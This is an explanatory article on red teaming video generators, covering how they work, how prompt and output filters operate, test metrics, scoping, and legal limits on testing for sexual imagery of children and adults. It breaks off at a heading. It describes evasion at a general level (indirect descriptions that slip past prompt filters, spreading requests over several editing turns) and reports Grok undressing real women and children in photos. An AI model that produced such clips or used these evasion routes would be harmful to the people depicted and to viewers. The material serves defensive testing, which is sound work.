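# Adversarial testing of video generation models, and how it differs from testing chatbots

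## How video generators work and how they differ from chatbots as test targets

A video generator is an AI system that produces a short clip, now usually with sound, from a written description, a picture, a recording or a mix of these. Companies offer these systems through apps and through programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software send requests automatically. The companies' rules forbid content such as sexual images of real people made without their consent, gore, extremist propaganda and footage for use in fraud. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system produce what its rules forbid, so that the developer can find the gaps before malicious users do.

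Many AI red teaming practices come from work on chatbots, where a tester types a message and reads the answer. Some carry over to video, but the harm in a clip may come from movement, from a real person's recognisable face, body or voice (their likeness), or from viewers mistaking the clip for a real recording. The safeguards that stop forbidden clips also sit mostly outside the model that generates them, so a test of the full product measures those safeguards as well as the model.

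### From a description to a clip

Ten seconds of film at 24 frames a second is 240 pictures, and working on every pixel directly would take a lot of computation, so video models work on a compressed version. DeepLearning.AI's article *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* describes how OpenAI's first Sora model, from 2024, did this. An encoder cut the frames into small patches, turned the patches into numbers, and then compressed them along the time dimension as well. Each of the resulting units, called tokens, covered a small area of the picture over a short stretch of time. A decoder learned to turn tokens back into video.

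A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, sat between the two. OpenAI added random noise to the tokens of real videos and trained the transformer to recover the clean tokens with the help of a detailed caption. To make a new clip, the system starts from noise alone. The transformer removes the noise step by step, and a numerical version of the user's prompt guides each step, as the coding school Scrimba explains in *Text to Video AI*. The decoder then turns the cleaned tokens into frames. Current models generate sound in the same pass.

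The transformer processes the tokens of the whole clip together, so each patch is shaped by patches elsewhere in the picture and at other moments. This keeps a face the same throughout the clip. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, members of the team said that a model that produces one frame after another tends to lose quality as it goes, and that generating everything at once avoids this. Generating everything at once is slower, however. MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds* describes a compromise called CausVid, in which a slow whole-clip model trains a faster one to predict the next frame.

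A video generator normally starts each run from new random noise, so the same request can produce a harmless clip once and a forbidden one the next time. A single harmless result is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe. A model that generates all the frames together also has no finished frame to inspect until the run is nearly over, whereas a chatbot's answer appears word by word and software can stop it partway through.

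Text, still images, sounds and existing videos can all steer the generation process, and each is called a conditioning input. ByteDance's technical report *Seedance 2.0* (2026) describes a model that takes all four and generates picture and sound jointly. Users can have it copy a person's appearance from one file, a movement from another and a voice from a third. Testers therefore have to consider files that look harmless individually but could be harmful in combination.

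### The generators in use in late 2026

OpenAI's Sora, probably the best-known video generator, is no longer publicly available. OpenAI closed the web and app versions on 26 April 2026 and scheduled the API to close on 24 September, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Sora was using a great deal of scarce computing power, and OpenAI wanted to narrow its focus, Axios reported in *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. It may return in another form. In October, the DoNews reporter 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI was negotiating to hand the model to a start-up whose founders include the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former research head Bill Peebles. They had not agreed on terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would get the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a neural network.

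Google's current model, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, came out on 5 November 2026. It makes clips of 3 to 15 seconds, while its predecessor's limit was 10 (Oberoi, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, 2026). Users can revise a clip turn by turn, specify its first and last frames, or extend it. Google offers the model through the Gemini app, the API, its cloud console, and the video tools Flow and Vids. Features differ between these products, so testing the model in one doesn't show how it behaves in the others.

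The Chinese developers currently offer longer clips. ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5 on 31 July. It produces up to 30 seconds in one pass and accepts up to 30 images, ten videos and ten sound clips as references, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). Users can extend a clip to a few minutes over several rounds. A successor may be close, since TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026) repeats a date from a filmmaker's social media post, but ByteDance has not confirmed it. Kling 4.0 came out in October. It also produces 30-second clips, matches lip movements to speech in several languages, and accepts prompts thousands of words long. Benchmark comparisons put it roughly level with Seedance 2.5 and another rival, Wan 3.0, according to gen-ai.news' *Kling AI drops version 4.0 with stereo audio, multilingual lip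 sync* (2026). Google's Veo 3.1 and the Grok Imagine model were also near the top of the public Arena rankings that ByteDance reproduced in April, behind Seedance 2.0.

There are also models that anyone can download and run. Scrimba's example is LTX-2.3, which generates video and sound together and which its developer, Lightricks, says is meant for local use. *DreamX-Creator 1.0* (2026) presents another, released with the software for running and evaluating it.

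This turnover makes it harder to rely on published tests. OpenAI described Sora's safeguards in some detail, but the product is no longer available. Google has published much less about the safeguards on its current products.

### The product around the model

Someone who opens a video app deals with a good deal more than the model. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) gives a clear example of the arrangement. (A system card, or model card, is a developer's published account of a model, its tests and its safeguards.)

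A prompt filter checked the user's text or uploads before generation started. If its classifiers, models that sort material into categories such as allowed and forbidden, flagged the request, the product did not run the video model. If the request passed, the model made the clip, and an output filter checked the finished frames, sound or transcript before the user saw it. OpenAI ran the frames, a transcript of the audio and a text description of the scene through its safety models. One set of classifiers looked specifically for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI also trained a separate model, which it called a reasoning monitor, to apply its content policies. This model could take in images as well as text.

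The second check is needed because a prompt doesn't reliably predict the clip it will produce. OpenAI describes output blocking as the safeguard for when someone gets past the input blocks. Output blocking is expensive because the company pays to generate even the clips it rejects.

Account enforcement backed up both filters. Users could report videos, and OpenAI combined automated detection with human review to find patterns of misuse. It removed content and penalised the people responsible, who could respond. Some misuse is visible only at this level. A ten-second clip of a woman at a desk recommending an investment may be a paid advertisement or a fraud that uses her face without permission, and the pixels can be identical. OpenAI acknowledged that identifying some forms of misuse requires more information than the clip contains.

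Developers can also leave a feature out. At launch, OpenAI did not let users turn one video into another, and it restricted uploads of photorealistic images of people. Google made a similar choice with the first Gemini Omni Flash model in May 2026. The model can change what a person in a video says, but according to its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), the company was restricting this ability while it worked out how to offer it safely. When a feature is missing, the tester's question narrows to whether users can get the same result another way.

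Clips that passed every check were then labeled. OpenAI used a visible moving watermark on downloads and Content Credentials (C2PA), which are signed metadata recording a file's origin and edits. Google uses SynthID, an invisible watermark hidden in the pixels or sound and readable by a matching detector. These labels provide provenance, or evidence of where a file came from and whether AI made it, but they don't block anything.

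A model with downloadable weights may come with none of these safeguards. Whoever runs it decides whether to filter prompts, and there is no account to suspend. The main remaining protection is what the developer did in training, such as removing explicit material from the data. A red team can still test such a model, but it cannot rely on a company's filters to fix the problems it finds.

### Who says no

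If a chatbot's training has worked, it answers a forbidden request with a written refusal. The same model that would have written the harmful text writes the refusal, so testers can learn from the wording. The model may explain what it will and won't do, provide part of what they asked for, or comply a few turns later. Many video generators have no comparable way to refuse. Denoising produces a clip whatever the prompt, and when a request is blocked, the filters generate the notice.

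A test of a video generator is therefore largely a test of its filters. OpenAI's account of its own red teaming fits this. Outside testers tried forbidden requests and uploads and looked for ways around the safety systems, and the examples OpenAI gives of the resulting fixes are changes to prompt filters, blocklists and classifier thresholds. The Sora 2 model itself probably had some safeguards too. OpenAI mentions protections built into the model, and for some tests it used a "helpful-only" version. That term normally means a version without safety refusals that a company uses internally to produce test material, which suggests that the ordinary version had some.

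The prompt filter may stop a tester's request, or the output filter may withhold the clip after the model makes it. An outsider who sees only an error notice often can't tell which filter was responsible. Sometimes a clip arrives but doesn't show what the tester asked for, perhaps because the model couldn't draw it. This result is neither a block nor a breach. The developer can log every stage and test each one alone, which gives internal teams a large advantage.

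Newer systems are more like chatbots in two ways. Gemini Omni Flash, for example, is a single transformer that takes text, images, audio and video, and users edit clips by conversing with it. Testers can therefore spread a request over several turns, as they do with chatbots, so that each edit looks minor compared with the one before. Google DeepMind still lists production filters among its main safeguards for the model.

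General-purpose chat models, which are not video generators themselves, have also begun to make videos by using other tools. DoNews' November 2026 column *AI视频生成没有「终局」* describes people using Claude Opus 5.5 to write code, find material, add a voice track and assemble a promotional film. In another example, GPT-6 Astra was given one open-ended instruction and researched, scripted and edited a video, using a tool to narrate it in a cloned voice. In these cases, a model that can refuse in words plans the work, while separate tools produce the voice and the pictures. A filter on one tool checks only that tool's part of the video, so a red team has to test the assembled film as well as the parts.

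### What testers count

The attack success rate is the share of test goals for which at least one attempt produced a forbidden clip. Suppose a team makes 20 attempts at each of 50 goals, and 25 of the 1,000 attempts produce forbidden clips, spread over 15 goals. The attack success rate is 30%, although only 2.5% of attempts worked. The higher figure better reflects the situation of a determined attacker, who can keep trying and needs only one success.

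The miss rate is the share of forbidden clips that the filters let through. To measure it, a team needs a stock of forbidden clips, which the helpful-only model can supply. OpenAI ran thousands of adversarial prompts through that version of Sora 2 and checked how much of the unsafe material its safety stack caught. It caught 95.1% of the violence and gore, a miss rate of just under 5%. A user's chance of receiving such a clip from the product would have been lower, because the prompt filter would have stopped some of the requests earlier and most users never ask for one.

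Over-blocking means refusing or blocking harmless requests. Teams have to report it alongside the miss rate, because a filter that blocked everything would have a miss rate of zero. OpenAI also measured this, as the share of benign material that got through.

The table compares a video generator with a chatbot that answers in text.

| | Chatbot | Video generator |
|---|---|---|
| Where the harm lies | In the words: instructions, abuse, false claims | In a frame, in the order of frames, in the sound, in a person's likeness, or in viewers' belief that the clip is a recording |
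| What the tester searches | Wordings and turns of conversation | Wordings, images, sounds, source videos and edits, with repeated runs from new noise |
| Cost of one attempt | Usually seconds and very little money | More time, and up to about a dollar for a 15-second clip |
| How the result is judged | A person or a model reads the reply | A person or a model examines the frames, their sequence and the sound |
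| After the output leaves the product | Readers meet it as text, which proves little by itself | The file can lose its labels and pass for evidence of a real event |

The dollar figure comes from Google's price for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, which AiSeek's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash extends video generation to 15 seconds* (2026) gives as $0.07 per second at 720p. The cost is small for one clip but adds up in a test that needs many goals and many attempts at each.

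Judging the output also takes more work. Frame-level harm is visible in a single still, so an image classifier can check for it. Sequence-level harm appears only in the order of frames or the changes between them. To keep up with the volume, teams use an automated judge, a model that takes a clip, or frames from it, and rates whether the clip breaks a rule. The judge can make mistakes, and if it receives only a few stills, they may leave out the harmful part of the clip.

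The last row of the table has the least to do with chatbots. *How does AI video generation work?* (Retta, 2026) reports a study by the video company Runway in which more than 90% of participants could not reliably tell clips by its Gen-4.5 model from real footage when they judged five-second videos one at a time. Runway sells the model and so has an interest in that result, but the whole industry is working towards realism. ByteDance had evaluators try to separate Seedance 2.0 clips from real ones and used what it learned to tune the model's look. Once someone has downloaded such a clip and posted it elsewhere, the company's filters and account penalties no longer apply, and a viewer who wants to know where it came from depends on whatever watermark or metadata survives.

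## Choosing what to test and what testers may lawfully produce

Before writing test cases, a red team has to decide which version of the system to test, what kind of user to imitate, which harms to look for, and what it must not generate even as a test. Security teams call the record of these choices the scope. The threat model describes who might misuse the system and how. A result means little without both. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), from the industry group Tech Coalition, points out that 500 harmful outputs from 1,000 attempts is a very different finding from 500 in 10 million. The meaning of a result also depends on what the testers were trying to find.

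### Which version of the system

A team can test the bare model, the API with its filters, or the consumer app. Testing the bare model shows how much harmful material the filters will have to catch, and testing the app shows how much reaches users. Suppose 100 forbidden requests produce 40 forbidden clips on the bare model and 2 in the app. The app looks fairly safe only because the filters stop the other 38, and one badly chosen classifier threshold could let them through.

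Safeguards, like features, can differ between the API and the app. In the Sora app, OpenAI applied stricter thresholds to users it believed were under 18. It also scanned API traffic for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but customers who met strict criteria could have that scanning removed. Testing through an ordinary API account would not have shown OpenAI how the safeguards worked for those customers. Testers need to record the product, the date and the type of account, including the owner's stated age.

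Open-weight models, which anyone can download, need a test with every filter off, because users can remove any filter the developer supplies. Results with the filters on are still useful to a company that hosts the model for its customers.

*VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared four open models with three commercial ones. The open models never refused a direct harmful request, and between 34% and 46% of those requests led to a harmful clip. The models probably weren't capable of generating many of the other requested clips, so a more capable successor could produce more harmful clips with no change in its safeguards. Amazon's Nova Reel, a commercial model, let through 19% of the direct requests and produced harmful clips for 8%. Pika, also commercial, let through 95% and produced harmful clips for 52%, more than any of the open models. Testers therefore can't assume that a hosted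 product has working filters.

People can also retrain an open model. Offenders train ordinary models on abuse imagery, or on pictures of one child, and sell the results to each other, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). A test of the model as released can't measure what it will do after retraining. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes the same point about checks before release. A team could get some indirect evidence by removing a harmless concept from a model and measuring how much retraining brings it back.

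### Whose behaviour to imitate

An ordinary user may ask for something harmless and get something harmful. To imitate such users, testers send many everyday requests, once or twice each, and count how many go wrong. Even a tiny rate can matter. If a product makes a million clips a day from harmless requests and one in 100,000 contains gore, about ten people a day see it, and some may be children.

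Attack success rate is the right measure for a persistent abuser, who has a goal and keeps trying. Such an abuser often targets one person, such as a former partner or a classmate, already has photographs of them, and needs no technical skill. In December 2025 Elon Musk announced that Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, could now edit images and video. Users asked it to strip real women and children in photographs down to bikinis or less, and Grok often complied, according to Pfefferkorn's (2026) summary in *There’s One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

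Organised deceivers, such as fraud rings or propaganda offices, have money, staff and other software. They can make a harmless-looking clip in one product, add a voice from another and write a false caption. Testers imitating them need permission to use outside tools and should judge the finished video. They will test fewer goals this way, and the result won't be a single percentage.

These users call for different methods. The Tech Coalition notes that automated testing covers many requests and gives better statistics, while experts working by hand are more likely to find a new line of attack. It also recommends testing in several languages and over several steps, since a fixed list of prompts may miss new tactics. A fixed list suits the ordinary user best and poorly imitates someone who reads each error notice and tries again.

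### Which harms to look for

*T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents an early list of harms for text-to-video models. Its 12 "aspects" draw on the usage policies for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's Llama 2 models and on a survey of dozens of AI safety practitioners. Anthropic's models and Llama 2 produced text, so part of the list comes from chatbot rules.

Five aspects concern what a viewer sees directly. Pornography covers nudity and sexual acts, and borderline pornography covers heavily sexualised clips without either. Violence includes self-harm and cruelty to animals. Gore means excessive blood or severe injuries, and disturbing content covers grotesque or horrific scenes that are less bloody.

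Two more categories concern permission to use the likeness of public figures and copyrighted or trademarked material, such as famous logos. Discrimination covers clips that demean a group. Political sensitivity covers insulting depictions of politicians, sensitive historical events and hate-group symbols. Illegal activities covers depictions of crimes from drug use to murder, and misinformation covers fabricated news and conspiracy theories.

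The twelfth aspect, temporal risk, is the only one specific to video and corresponds to sequence-level harm. Miao and colleagues divide it into harmful actions, objects that turn into something else, and meanings that build up across elements such as subtitles.

The benchmark's 4,400 prompts came from three sources. VidProM, a collection of 1.67 million prompts that real people had typed into video generators, supplied 2,325 of them, or about 53%. A text classifier scored the VidProM prompts, and the researchers reviewed those that scored above 0.8. GPT-4 wrote another 1,230, which people edited and checked for near-duplicates. The remaining 845 came from three published methods for attacking image generators. The researchers release the attack prompts only on request.

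The classifier picked the prompts from real users because their wording looked explicit, so they represent people already asking for something forbidden. Someone who generates a harmful clip by accident would rarely type any of them, and a carefully worded request would probably have scored too low to be selected.

The benchmark also predates many features of current products. Every test case is text, so it doesn't cover uploaded photographs or the editing of existing video. It has no category for sound, and a cloned voice asking for money would fit only loosely under misinformation. The likeness category covers public figures but not private individuals, who were the main victims in the Grok episode. None of the 12 definitions mentions children. Potter and colleagues' list of 13 categories fills another gap by including physical harm, such as rapid flashing that can trigger seizures in people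 with photosensitive epilepsy.

A developer's list differs because it has to support decisions about real customers. OpenAI's rules for Sora 2 prohibited using anyone's likeness, famous or not, without permission. They also prohibited threats, harassment, defamation, non-consensual intimate imagery, incitement to violence, impersonation, fraud, and anything that exploits or sexualises minors. Several of these prohibitions depend on who consented or what the user intends. OpenAI's outside testers used more visual categories, including nudity, extremism, self-harm, gore and political persuasion, with youth safety and likeness added.

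Some clips that count as unsafe in T2VSafetyBench would be acceptable in many products. A murder in a crime drama falls under illegal activities, and a monster film could fall under disturbing content. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts might encourage over-correction and that their reviewers' culture might bias the judgments. A red team can use the categories as a checklist but has to rewrite each one to match the product's rules before counting failures. Otherwise the attack success rate will include clips that the developer intends to allow.

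A developer's published results can also cover less than its rules do. OpenAI's main evaluation of Sora 2 included figures for adult sexual content with and without a likeness, self-harm, violence and gore, political persuasion, and extremism or hate. It included none for fraud or the protection of minors. Fraud is hard to score because it depends on context, and there is also a legal obstacle to testing protections for minors.

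### Sexual images of children

Most countries prohibit making sexual images of children for any purpose, so a red team can't test a generator by asking it for one. There is good reason for the ban to cover tests, because the damage from most synthetic content comes from sharing it, but the harm of CSAM is complete once the material exists, as Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt explain in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*.

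The ban also leaves developers unsure whether their safeguards work, while the problem is growing. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes abuse imagery, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The UK government's factsheet gives the increase as 26,385%, which implies about 13 videos in 2024.

Developers have three main substitutes for a direct test. One is to give the output classifier to an organisation with legal authority to hold real abuse material. The organisation runs the classifier on its collection and reports the scores. The scores show how well the classifier recognises that collection, but not whether the generator can produce such material or whether the classifier would recognise the generator's version of it. The process is also slow. In *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani,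 2025), an engineer at Thorn, a non-profit that builds child protection technology, described waiting for partners' feedback.

A team can also use lawful requests to test separately whether a model can depict children and whether it can depict nude adults. Thorn suggests that a model with both abilities can combine them, so the team treats such a model as dangerous. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't measure how readily the model combines the two or whether the product's filters would block the output.

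The third substitute is to check the training data and remove abuse images, all images of children, or all sexual content. Matching files against a database of known abuse images misses new ones, and AISI lists reliable detection in training data among the unsolved technical problems. Removing a whole concept is also difficult. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about an experiment in which researchers used automatic filtering to remove about 94% of the training data for a concept such as images of children. The resulting model could still produce a child wearing glasses. The result was preliminary, and this harmless combination stood in for the illegal one, but it is a reason not to treat a filtered dataset as proof of safety.

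Illegal material may also appear by accident during a lawful test. The Tech Coalition advises companies to write procedures for this in advance. Companies must report such material to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) or the relevant authority elsewhere. The coalition has a reporting template that marks the material as coming from a test, so that police don't search for a suspect or victim as they usually would.

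#### The law in Britain, the United States and the EU

In Britain, section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows a minister to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence against prosecution. The section covers testing whether a technology can be used to create prohibited material, so it could apply to an ordinary video generator as well as one an offender has adapted.

The power came into force on 29 June 2026, but it doesn't protect anyone until the government writes the regulations, gets Parliament's approval and then authorises particular organisations. There was no sign of any regulations by early December 2026, so a British developer should assume that direct testing is still a crime.

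The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) outlines the likely scheme. Authorisations could carry conditions and fees, ministers could suspend or withdraw them, and breaking the conditions could become an offence punishable by a fine. Candidates for authorisation include AI developers and charities such as the IWF, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. AISI expects only a few organisations to be authorised, with safeguards to prevent leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing.

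The same Act contains a new offence of making, possessing or supplying a model adapted to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence had not come into force by August 2026. Once it does, a researcher who downloads such a model to study it may also need the testing defence, though the offence has a separate defence for work to prevent or investigate crime.

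In the United States, companies and researchers had no federal protection for this kind of testing when Mithani reported on it in September 2025. Arkansas had exempted adversarial testing from its own possession law, but a state exemption doesn't prevent federal prosecution. According to Lawfare, the First Amendment protects wholly artificial images if no real child was involved, unless they are legally obscene. Testers can't safely rely on this, because they don't know before a clip appears whether it will be obscene or resemble a real child. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) contrasts a US ruling with British law, and the difference between the two countries is still an open question for investigators.

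Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to pass a narrow "safe harbor", a law protecting testers who meet set conditions. The Justice Department could instead promise not to prosecute testers, as it did for good-faith security researchers in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw the promise. In response to the objection that offenders might pose as testers, Pfefferkorn proposes protecting only a company's employees and contractors. Another objection is that the law would help large technology companies, which some in Congress would rather punish. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* supports the change but expresses doubt that xAI has much interest in making its model safer. Legal protection would help companies that already want to test but wouldn't make other companies start.

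Congress has paid more attention to liability for abuse material than to permission to test. A bill from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim would protect companies that screen their training data in good faith, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse*. In June 2026 other senators moved to attach several child safety bills to the annual defence bill, including one that would let victims sue companies hosting abuse material, according to MLex's *US senators add online safety provisions to the defense authorization* (2026).

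The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse required member states to criminalise the production of child sexual abuse material, which it defined to include realistic images of children who don't exist. Criminal law remains largely national, so a team working in several EU countries needs legal advice for each country where it generates, stores or reviews clips. A British authorisation may not count there. In 2026, the IWF urged the EU to act after finding more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025.

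### Intimate images of real adults

Testing for sexual images of adults can also break criminal law. The offences covered by Britain's planned testing defence include creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult and possessing extreme pornography. According to the UK government's memorandum, companies are legally blocked from testing for such images or face significant legal risk. A tester who uploads a stranger's photograph and asks the product to undress the person may commit an offence even if the filter blocks the request.

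Consent makes a more direct test possible. The team recruits adults who agree in writing to the use of their photographs, the kinds of clips that may result, who will see the material and when it will be deleted. Participants should be able to withdraw. Employees may find it hard to say no to their employer, so outside volunteers or paid performers are a better choice. The team should exclude anyone who could pass for under 18 from the sexual tests, since the generator might make them look younger. Even with consent, laws on obscenity and extreme pornography can still apply.

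Testers can also count a mild violation as a failure. If the product's rules forbid removing any clothing from a person in an uploaded photograph, a clip in which the jacket comes off and the shirt starts to is already a failure, and the team can stop without testing whether the model would remove more.

Consenting volunteers can't stand in for celebrities, because a filter may be triggered by famous names or faces. Testers can use harmless requests about real public figures instead. OpenAI did not allow Sora 2 to generate public figures from text at launch, so a video of a recognisable prime minister reading a weather forecast would have been a failure without humiliating anyone. Testing whether a product correctly checks a user's claim of consent is a separate task.

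The people who review the clips also need protection. Miao and colleagues warned their volunteers about distressing material, showed them examples in advance and let them leave at any time. Outside testers also risk losing their accounts. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* examined seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for independent research. An outside team should get the developer's written permission before it starts, though no developer can authorize it to break the criminal law.

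### A worked scope for an imaginary generator

A hypothetical company is about to launch a generator that makes 10-second clips with sound. Users type a description and may add one photograph. The company offers the generator through an app and an API, filters prompts and finished clips, and doesn't release the weights.

Testing everything equally would take a lot of work. Twelve harms, two entry points (text alone, or text with a photograph) and three types of user make 72 combinations. With 20 goals for each combination and 20 attempts at each goal, the team would generate 28,800 clips, or 80 hours of footage. At $0.07 a second, Google's current price for a comparable model, that would cost about $20,000. A company can afford this, but much of the footage would be unpleasant, and someone would have to check at least part of it.

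The table sets priorities by the severity of the harm, how easily the user could cause it, and whether anyone could undo it afterwards.

| Harm | Entry point | User | Priority | Reason and limits on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving a child | Text; photograph | All three | Highest | Creation alone does the damage. No generation: use the lawful substitutes and prepare a reporting procedure |
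| Sexualised clip of a real adult | Photograph | Persistent abuser | Highest | One picture of the victim is enough. Use consenting adults, after legal advice |
| Real person appears to endorse a fraud | Photograph | Organised deceiver | High | Victims lose money, and the clip may look like ordinary advertising. Use consenting adults and an invented company |
| Fake recording of a public event | Text; photograph | Organised deceiver | High | Ten seconds can pass for a phone recording. Use invented events and keep the clips off the internet |
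| Humiliation or threats against a private person | Photograph | Persistent abuser | High | The clip may contain no nudity or gore for a classifier to find. Use consenting adults |
| Gore or nudity after a harmless request | Text; photograph | Ordinary user | High | Few cases per million clips, but many users, including teenagers. Use everyday requests and photographs of consenting adults |
| Extremist propaganda | Text | Organised deceiver | Medium | Serious, but the group can also make it with other tools. Restrict access to the clips |
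| Harm visible only across the sequence | Text; photograph | Persistent abuser | Medium | A filter that checks separate frames may miss it. Raise the priority if the output filter works that way |
| Rapid flashing | Text | Ordinary user | Medium | It can injure a viewer, but software can measure it cheaply. Don't show the clips to reviewers |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | Text; photograph | Ordinary user | Lower | Mainly a commercial loss, which the company can often settle later. Keep test clips private |

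Many of the entries in the top half of the table are there because an abuser can supply a photograph. Without one, an abuser would have to describe a private person in words, and the result would rarely be recognisable. If the company ran short of time, it could restrict photographs of people at launch, as OpenAI did with Sora 2, and test that feature later.

For the first row, the team can test part of the safeguard without generating any video. OpenAI used classifiers to detect a possible minor in an uploaded picture, then tightened the thresholds for anything made from it. Our imaginary company could run its own age classifier on licensed, everyday photographs of children and adults and count the mistakes. This would measure how often the stricter rules apply when they should, but not whether those rules are strict enough.

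The team should divide its attempts unevenly as well. For the ordinary user, it might send 5,000 harmless requests once each. For the persistent abuser, it might choose 50 goals, allow 50 attempts at each, and let testers change their approach after every refusal. For the organised deceiver, two or three specialists could work for a week with any lawful outside tools. If the company later decided to release the weights, it would first have to repeat the permitted generation tests on the bare model, because it could not recall downloaded copies.

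## Requests that describe a forbidden scene without naming it

Persistent abusers soon learn not to name forbidden content in a prompt. They can instead describe what the camera would see, which gives the prompt filter nothing obvious to match. An ordinary user's harmless request can also accidentally produce a clip that breaks the rules.

### Words and pictures

Chatbots have this problem too, but probably to a smaller degree. Even if the request is indirect, a harmful answer has to state the harmful information in words, which a text classifier can check. The chatbot also has to infer what the user wants before it can help, and it can refuse at that point. A video generator can draw a scene from its shapes, colours and movements even if no part of the system has recognised what the scene is. A 20-word prompt also specifies very little of what appears in ten seconds of footage, and the model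 fills in the rest from patterns in its training data.

Suppose a video generator's rules forbid reproducing company logos. If a user types the name of a large hamburger chain, the filter has a word to match. Another user asks for a tall roadside sign with two rounded yellow arches joined in the middle, and most people would recognise the result. A third asks only for a row of burger restaurants on an American highway at night, and gets the sign because the training footage included many such signs. The developer can't list every description that would produce the logo, and blocking every request for a yellow letter M would also block a teacher who wants an alphabet poster.

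Testers can state exactly what they are looking for. Let *p* be the prompt, *z* the random noise that starts the run, and *G*(*p*, *z*) the resulting clip. A text judge *T* rates the prompt and a video judge *V* rates the clip. The team wants cases where

*T*(*p*) = safe and *V*(*G*(*p*, *z*)) = unsafe.

Because *z* changes from run to run, each prompt produces such results at a certain rate. The choice of *T* also affects which prompts the team finds. If *T* is the product's own filter, the team will find whatever that filter misses, including prompts any person would have recognised as harmful. If *T* is a panel of people, the team will find prompts that even a very good reader would have let through.

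*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest held in 2023 in which people typed prompts into image generators and submitted the harmful pictures they got. Five trained raters checked each submission, and the participant earned points for every rater who thought the prompt was safe and the picture unsafe. For half of the submissions, participants said they had used no particular trick.

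Automatic text classifiers missed 69% of the prompts that the raters judged unsafe, while image classifiers missed 14% of the unsafe pictures. Raters and text classifiers agreed that 657 of the prompts were safe, yet 64% of those prompts had produced a picture that the raters judged unsafe. Participants submitted only pictures they considered harmful, so the 64% does not show how often this happens in ordinary use. But a better text classifier could not have caught these cases, because the human raters had also judged the prompts safe.

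### What each filter can see

The benchmark T2VSafetyBench provides a rough natural experiment because the four generators that Miao and colleagues tested in 2024 had different filters. The percentages are the shares of clips that GPT-4, the automated judge, rated unsafe.

| Generator | Filters | Pornography | Violence | Gore | Political sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pika | Prompt only | 22.3% | 54.3% | 95.2% | 10.6% |
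| Gen-2 | Output only | 0.4% | 63.6% | 0.0% | 59.3% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | Both | 0.1% | 56.8% | 19.4% | 70.2% |
| Open-Sora 1.1 | Neither | 49.2% | 95.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |

Pika let through nearly all the gore and very little of the political material, and Gen-2 did the reverse. Miao and colleagues attribute Pika's political result to a text detector that matched sensitive keywords. This is plausible because a user who wants a video of a particular politician usually has to name them, whereas there are many ways to describe blood. An output filter can detect blood in the frames, but it may fail to identify a person or to detect that a scene is politically sensitive.

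However, the table doesn't prove this explanation. The models differed in training and ability, and Open-Sora, which had no filter, produced less gore than Pika. Stable Video Diffusion had both filters but the worst political result. Miao and colleagues also think that Gen-2 scored zero for gore because of its training, since its clips contained no blood for a filter to catch. The pornography column is better evidence for output filters, because they report that the filters of Gen-2 and Stable Video Diffusion stopped nearly all of those requests.

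Image generators show a similar split. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested FLUX1.1-Pro, which checked finished pictures, and the API version of DALL-E 3, which checked both the text and the picture. FLUX refused 97% of harmful requests for violence but only 10% of those for private information about individuals. DALL-E 3 refused 54% and 55% respectively. A finished picture of a driving licence looks much the same whether or not the user had any right to see it.

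In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared different filters using the same prompts and the same generator, a small open model that shows viewers each piece of a clip as soon as it is ready. The prompt filter, a language model that decided whether to refuse each request, blocked 366 of 374 requests that named the harm and none of 225 harmless ones. The eight harmful requests it passed produced nothing harmful. Without a filter, clips from the harmful requests would have shown viewers an average of 46 harmful frames out of 81. An image classifier that checked every frame cut this to about 9, and a model that checked each piece as video cut it to about 1.

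The prompt filter looks like the best choice for requests like these, and it was by far the fastest, taking 0.04 seconds per clip against 1.85 for the video model. Cao and colleagues then wrote 509 requests that had an unsafe intention but never named the harm, and the same filter blocked only 21.8% of them. It blocked almost the same share, 20.8%, of plainly harmless requests set in risky surroundings, so it could barely distinguish the two kinds of request.

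The harmless requests set in risky surroundings also produced harmful clips 23.8% of the time (95% confidence interval about 17% to 32%). The automated judges flagged 2.7% of ordinary control footage, so false alarms explain only a small part of the result. The generator was small and had little or no safety training, so a commercial model might do much better. But a more thorough prompt filter can't solve this problem, because the prompts contain no request for harm.

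### How current systems respond

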